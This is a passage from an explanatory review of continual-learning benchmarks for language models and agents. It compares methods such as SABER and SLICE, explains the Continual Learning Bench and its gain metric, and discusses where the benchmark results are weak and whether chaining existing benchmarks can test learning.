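*Turning Back Without Forgetting* (Tiwari and Ji, 2026) ran the same methods on Long Sequence and on the 15-task Super-NaturalInstructions stream. Long Sequence has several tasks that are nearly the same, such as its four sentiment datasets, whereas most of the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks require the model to write different kinds of text. All the methods except replay freeze most or all of the model, and most of them train a separate prompt (a small set of extra inputs) for each task. The table gives results for T5-Large (770 million weights) in the first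 of two task orders.

| | Long Sequence: final score | Backward transfer | Super-NaturalInstructions: final score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 56.2 | −12.2 | 33.7 | −14.2 |
| Learning to Prompt | 60.4 | −1.4 | 14.3 | −1.5 |
| LFPT5 | 69.4 | −0.8 | 36.4 | −0.3 |
| ProgPrompt | 75.4 | −0.1 | 38.8 | −0.3 |
| CODA-Prompt | 76.2 | −0.5 | 42.3 | −1.0 |
| SHLPT | 77.4 | −0.3 | 43.9 | −0.1 |
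| SAPT | 78.1 | −0.5 | 43.8 | −0.5 |
| SABER | 80.5 | +1.8 | 45.5 | +1.9 |

The methods rank in almost the same order in both halves of the table. The clear exception is Learning to Prompt, which beats replay on Long Sequence but falls far behind it on the more varied stream. It falls behind because it failed to learn the varied tasks, not because it forgot them. Its backward transfer barely changes between the two streams, and adding back the points lost to forgetting gives it a score of about 16 just after training on each varied task, compared with about 47 for replay. In the second task order, SAPT also drops from first to third among the seven older methods when the stream changes.

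SABER, Tiwari and Ji's own method, is the only one that improved on earlier tasks while training on later ones. For each new task, it picks the earlier prompts that seem related and adjusts them, but only in directions their original training did not use. Without the selection step, backward transfer on Long Sequence fell from about +2 to −1.8.

Combining tasks that people would consider related sometimes reduced accuracy. In one test, updating the prompt for Yelp reviews while learning Amazon reviews, without SABER's restriction, lowered accuracy on Yelp by 12 points. A second comparison in the same paper shows a half-point gain for that pair under unrestricted updates, so the figures for single pairs are not very reliable.

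Pasquali and colleagues tried to build hard streams from tasks with conflicting gradients, meaning that a training step that improves one task makes another worse. They searched all 1.37 million ways of choosing five tasks from 46 in Super-NaturalInstructions and kept three sets whose gradients conflicted most. They then used these sets, two standard Super-NaturalInstructions streams and TRACE to compare four ways of setting the starting values of LoRA's added matrices. These included LoRAM, which scales the starting values to match the model's own weights, and LoRA-GA, which derives them from the new task's gradient. SLICE, the paper's method, also uses that gradient but removes the part that conflicts with old tasks.

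| Final average score | Standard 1 | Standard 2 | TRACE | Opposing 1 | Opposing 2 | Opposing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 11.1 | 9.0 | 10.3 | 12.5 | 25.1 | 4.3 |
| LoRAM | 10.0 | 5.7 | 8.9 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| LoRA-GA | 10.9 | 32.8 | 14.5 | 17.6 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| SLICE, full correction | 10.1 | 31.6 | 14.6 | 29.5 | 14.2 | 16.6 |

The same search produced both opposing streams, but SLICE is best on the first, five points ahead of LoRAM, and last on the second, 17 points behind LoRAM. SLICE loses to ordinary LoRA on two of the six streams, although Pasquali and colleagues write that it consistently improves final performance. On TRACE, it beats ordinary LoRA by a seemingly large margin but LoRA-GA by only a tenth of a point, while a version of SLICE with a weaker correction beats LoRA-GA by one point.

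Opposing gradients did not reliably cause forgetting either. Ordinary LoRA lost 22 points to forgetting on the third opposing stream but only 1.4 on the second, compared with 9.8 on the second standard stream.

The choice of base model can change the ranking of methods as much as the task stream does. On HeteroCLBench with Llama-3, replay is the best of the older methods and beats MoE-LoRA by more than seven points. When Wang and colleagues switched to Qwen-2.5, MoE-LoRA became the best older method with 61.2, and TASER scored 64.7. On a stream of 15 text-classification tasks with Llama-3, I-LoRA was the best older method, and TASER scored 86.7, compared with 87.0 for joint training.

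Rankings change between streams, but these experiments don't show that task dissimilarity is the reason. Replay finishes last on Long Sequence in Tiwari and Ji's table and first among the older methods on HeteroCLBench, but the two papers used different models and versions of replay. The small gap between TASER and joint training on the classification stream suggests that good methods are harder to tell apart when tasks are similar.

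### The case against chaining benchmarks

Models learn from all of these streams by updating their weights. Companies usually deploy language models with fixed weights, so any learning during use comes from what software puts into the model's context (the text it reads before answering). An agent is such a model combined with software that lets it take steps, such as running a database query. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent improves with experience.

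They argue that stringing existing benchmarks together can't answer this because benchmark builders choose items to be diverse and independent, so solving one doesn't help with the next. They add that a strong model may have learned enough in pretraining to answer the items anyway, in which case the test couldn't distinguish a strong model that learns nothing from one that learns. In the conference talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) said the question he is asked most is why people can't simply chain existing benchmarks.

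Asawa and colleagues set three conditions for admitting a stream to their benchmark:

- Headroom: any system's first attempts must score well below the maximum, because what there is to learn is specific to the stream and general training doesn't supply it.
- Shared structure: the items must have something in common that a system can discover and reuse, and nobody tells the system what it is.
- A learning mechanism: early items must produce evidence, such as error messages or test failures, that helps with later ones.

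Two or three experts in each field then checked whether the work was realistic and whether experience should help. The result has 301 items in six streams. Asawa and colleagues call a whole stream a "task" and each item an "instance".

| Stream | Items | What a system can learn | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum monitoring | 90 | Which radio transmitters exist, including silent ones | Reporting the right frequency bands |
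| Codebase adaptation | 19 | Layout, tests and habits of two software projects | Fixing a bug in few steps |
| Cohort studies | 20 | What drives survival in an invented disease, across five biased studies | Accurate survival estimates |
| Database exploration | 40 | Table names, units and oddities of one database | A correct answer after few queries |
| Exploitable poker | 120 | Fixed habits of three kinds of opponent | Profit per hand |
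| Sales prediction | 12 | Growth and price effects across three shops | Small forecast errors |

(Asawa and colleagues shorten the name to CL-Bench. Tencent and Fudan University have an unrelated test with nearly the same name, which, as Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page describes, checks whether a model can reason from new facts in its context.)

### Forty questions about one database

In the database stream, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews in a database it has never seen. Asawa and colleagues shortened the column names (for example, "price" became "prc"), added misleading columns, and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for the other two product groups.

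The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{queries used}}{15}$$

and a wrong one scores 0. Suppose the question asks how many purchases of electronics are verified. An agent that remembers the right table and column needs one query and scores 0.93. An agent that has to find them again might need three queries and would score 0.80.

After question 20, the database changes without warning. A new price column appears beside the old one, one table gets a new name, and some dates move into separate year and month columns. An agent that relies on its old notes will write queries that fail. Forgetting is partly the right thing to do here, but the formulas for backward transfer always count it as a loss.

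### Gain over a system without memory

A high score could come from learning or from a strong model, so Asawa and colleagues run every system twice. In one run it keeps whatever it has stored from earlier items, and in the other they reset it before each item. The difference between the two scores is the gain. To average across streams, they divide it by the room for improvement:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{memory}} - \bar r_{\text{reset}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{reset}}}$$

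Here $\bar r_{\text{memory}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{reset}}$ are the mean scores in the two runs, and $r_{\max}$ is the best possible mean. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.551 on the database stream with memory and 0.205 without. Its gain is 0.346 / 0.795, or 43.6%.

The formula has the same form as Wołczyk and colleagues' forward transfer, with the system's own reset copy as the reference model. A second measure, normalised reward, replaces the reset score in both places with the score of one fixed system, GPT-5.4 without memory, so that it compares absolute performance.

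### Full context against dedicated memory

The simplest system, full-context learning, keeps the entire history of earlier items in the model's context. A notepad version lets the model keep its own notes instead. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the most relevant ones, and ACE maintains a growing list of lessons. The table shows most of the 12 systems. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

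| System and model | Gain (%) | Reward (%) | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 | $30 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 | $39 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 | $18 |
| Full context, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 | $18 |
| Full context, Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 10.2 | $50 |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 | $32 |
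| Full context, Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 8.0 | $8 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 | $63 |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 | $14 |
| Full context, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 | $15 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that full context beats systems built to manage memory. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 it beat the notepad, but with GPT-5.4 Mem0 gained as much as full context at the same cost. ACE did poorly and cost the most.

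The paper also lists raw totals for each stream, from which one can calculate the gain stream by stream.

| Gain (%), calculated | Full context, Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | Full context, GPT-5.4 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum monitoring | 24 | 23 | 38 | 20 |
| Codebase adaptation | 23 | 8 | 7 | 27 |
| Cohort studies | 7 | 16 | −2 | −3 |
| Database exploration | 25 | 11 | 24 | 36 |
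| Exploitable poker | 3 | −25 | −4 | −2 |
| Sales prediction | 71 | 75 | 57 | 42 |

Almost half of the winner's average comes from sales prediction, which has only 12 items. More than half of the gap between full context and the notepad comes from poker, where Sonnet 4.6 played worse with the notepad than with no memory. Without the poker stream, the two systems would be about three points apart. The notepad's 16% on cohort studies is also misleading, because its estimates were worse than a naive guess in both runs, though less so with notes.

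Asawa and colleagues averaged five runs with memory but ran each reset version only once. In poker, GPT-5.4's total profit without memory was 81, 90, 134 and 142 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes) in four systems, even though reset systems with the same model differ little. Chance in that single run can therefore raise or lower a system's measured gain from memory, and the confidence intervals don't account for this variation.

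The transcripts show two ways of failing. In the sales stream, an agent reacted to the latest feedback each time and ignored what it knew about long-run demand. It decided that its sales forecast for a bed frame in New York had been too high and forecast about 230 sales a year for the next five years. A year later, it decided that this was too low and forecast growth from 321 to 580. In the cohort studies, an agent with a notepad submitted the same estimate for 28 of the 36 patient groups, although it had seen evidence about them in earlier studies.

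Poker also tests whether an agent retains old knowledge. The first type of opponent returns at hand 51 and the second at hand 96, much as CTrL's direct-transfer stream returns to its first task.

### Results with newer models

The official leaderboard, on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, still lists the original 12 systems, although the company lists much newer models for its other tests. Some scores differ from the paper's. On the page, full context and Claude Code share the top gain of 24.1%, and the notepad with Sonnet 4.6 has a reward of 13.2% instead of 3.5%. The costs match the paper's, so these are probably the same runs with different scaling.

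In *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (October 2026), Xiao, Lu and colleagues ran the six streams with the newer models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Gain on Continual Learning Bench (%) | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 19.1 | 29.9 | 23.4 |
| Five most relevant past items | 16.5 | 26.8 | 19.0 |
| Mem0 | 10.3 | 22.0 | 9.2 |
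| ACE | 4.2 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| ReHarness | 21.7 | 31.7 | 23.3 |

Full history again beats Mem0 and ACE with every model, which supports the original finding better than the GPT-5.4 results did. ReHarness, the paper's method, writes a short lesson after each item. If a lesson misleads on a later item, a second agent corrects the lesson using the record it came from. After sorting numbers in descending order, for example, an agent might note "put larger numbers first", and the correction would limit this to requests for descending order. On these streams ReHarness is at most 2.6 points ahead of full history, though across all the paper's tests it needed about a third as many tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for).

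Even the best gain is less than a third of the possible improvement. At least on streams where learning is possible, most current systems learn less than half of what they could.

### Can existing items show improvement after all?

Xiao and colleagues also tested writing assignments from two existing benchmarks, arranged by subject into five streams. This is close to the chaining that Asawa and colleagues reject, and the results mostly support their objection. Full history changed the three models' scores by 6.3%, 2.4% and −1.3%, far less than on Continual Learning Bench. ReHarness did better, with gains of 16.0%, 9.6% and 6.4%, so the models could still learn something useful from these streams. But another AI model scored the texts, and it may have preferred a style that the lessons encouraged.

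Chaining existing items works much better when they share an environment. In *Measure Learning at Steady State*, Bajaj (2026) asked models 174 existing questions about one Formula 1 database from BIRD-SQL, a public benchmark, in their official order. GPT-5.6 Luna made between 4.4 and 4.8 queries per question when each question started a fresh conversation, and 1.1 when all the questions were in one long conversation. The number it answered correctly rose from between 65 and 67 to 74. GPT-5.6 Terra's correct answers rose from 63 to 87.

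Bajaj uses the experiment to criticise short streams. The long conversation cut Luna's queries by 69% over the first 40 questions and by 83% over the last 40. But the reset version, which can't change over time, also needed more queries at the end than at the start (5.6 against 4.0), so the later questions must have been harder to explore. The larger saving is therefore partly due to the questions themselves. Bajaj also ran the long conversation only once per model.

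His point about cost is stronger. By the last question, Luna had to read about 95,000 tokens of history, and the long conversation cost $9.92, compared with about $4.50 for fresh ones. Summarising the history whenever it passed 25,000 tokens kept the queries low but raised the total cost to $12.73. A benchmark of 40 items is too short to show this, and Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that their streams are shorter than many real deployments.

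Continual Learning Bench takes its 19 programming problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs that researchers normally treat as independent. Asawa and colleagues took 9 from one software project and 10 from another, each from a single period of development. Similarly, *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) takes 90 consulting questions from a benchmark of independent workplace tasks and groups them by the set of files they refer to, which gives six streams of 11 to 18 questions. Asawa and colleagues write that their three conditions rule out chaining existing benchmarks. The conditions do rule out chaining unrelated items, but existing items about the same database or project can meet them.

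### Skills that weight updates destroy

The argument about chaining is also limited to learning from experience during use, which a stream of unrelated or familiar items can't test because it gives the model nothing to learn. Such a stream can still test whether a model keeps the skills it already has. A model that already does well on a task has more to lose, and the 13.5 points that Llama-3 lost on HeteroCLBench are a real loss whatever the tasks have in common.

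None of the 12 systems tested on Continual Learning Bench could permanently lose earlier abilities, because their weights never changed. Clearing the context restores the original model exactly. An engineer who fine-tunes a model on new data every month can restore an earlier version only by keeping its weights, and a gain score would not show which abilities the last update damaged.

In his talk, Asawa also objects that weight-update streams put too little emphasis on learning from few examples, and that it is hard to find tasks on which a frontier model still has anything to learn. The weight-update studies support the second objection. Meng and colleagues' small model had little to gain from more data on common text tasks. With Qwen-2.5 on HeteroCLBench, plain fine-tuning beat several methods designed to prevent forgetting, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the model's earlier instruction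 training had already prepared it for such tasks. These findings weaken claims about transfer on such streams, but they don't undermine a measured drop in a score.

The two tests will have to be combined if systems start to update their weights during use. Asawa expects this to be the more promising route and plans to add it to the benchmark. A system that changed its weights while learning one database could show a high gain but become worse at translation, and the six streams would not reveal the decline. Pasquali and colleagues already check for this kind of decline by testing the model after each stream on common-sense questions and general instructions that it never trained on.

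### One environment, many items

Each stream on Continual Learning Bench splits one environment into related items, so it resembles Split MNIST more than TRACE. Researchers split a single dataset to isolate forgetting, whereas Continual Learning Bench uses related items so that what a system learns from earlier ones can help with later ones. Many split benchmarks would be poor tests of whether a system learns from experience, since a network that has learned to tell a 0 from a 1 has learned little that helps it identify a 9.

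A single environment also needs boundaries, and the benchmark divides it into stages, such as the questions before and after the database changes. Later papers, including *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026), keep these stages fixed and shuffle items only within them. Asawa and colleagues split the gain into two parts. The gain on the first item of each stage measures how well old knowledge carries over, and the gain on the remaining items measures how quickly the system adapts. The first part is calculated from very few items. The database stream has two, and the system has no experience yet at one of them.

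*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 streams of five assignments each. People wrote the assignments so that later ones reuse information and files from earlier ones. The best of 17 agent configurations completed 47.67% of the assignments, even with feedback on its mistakes and a chance to revise.

The aggregated design is also returning in tests of agents. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) combines all six streams of Continual Learning Bench with 97 requests from customers of a simulated bank into one stream of 398 items. An agent that keeps a single memory must work out which lessons apply to each item. This may be as easy as telling a house number from a flower in the Visual Decathlon, because a request about a bank account looks nothing like a poker hand. Two databases with similar tables but different units would be a harder test.
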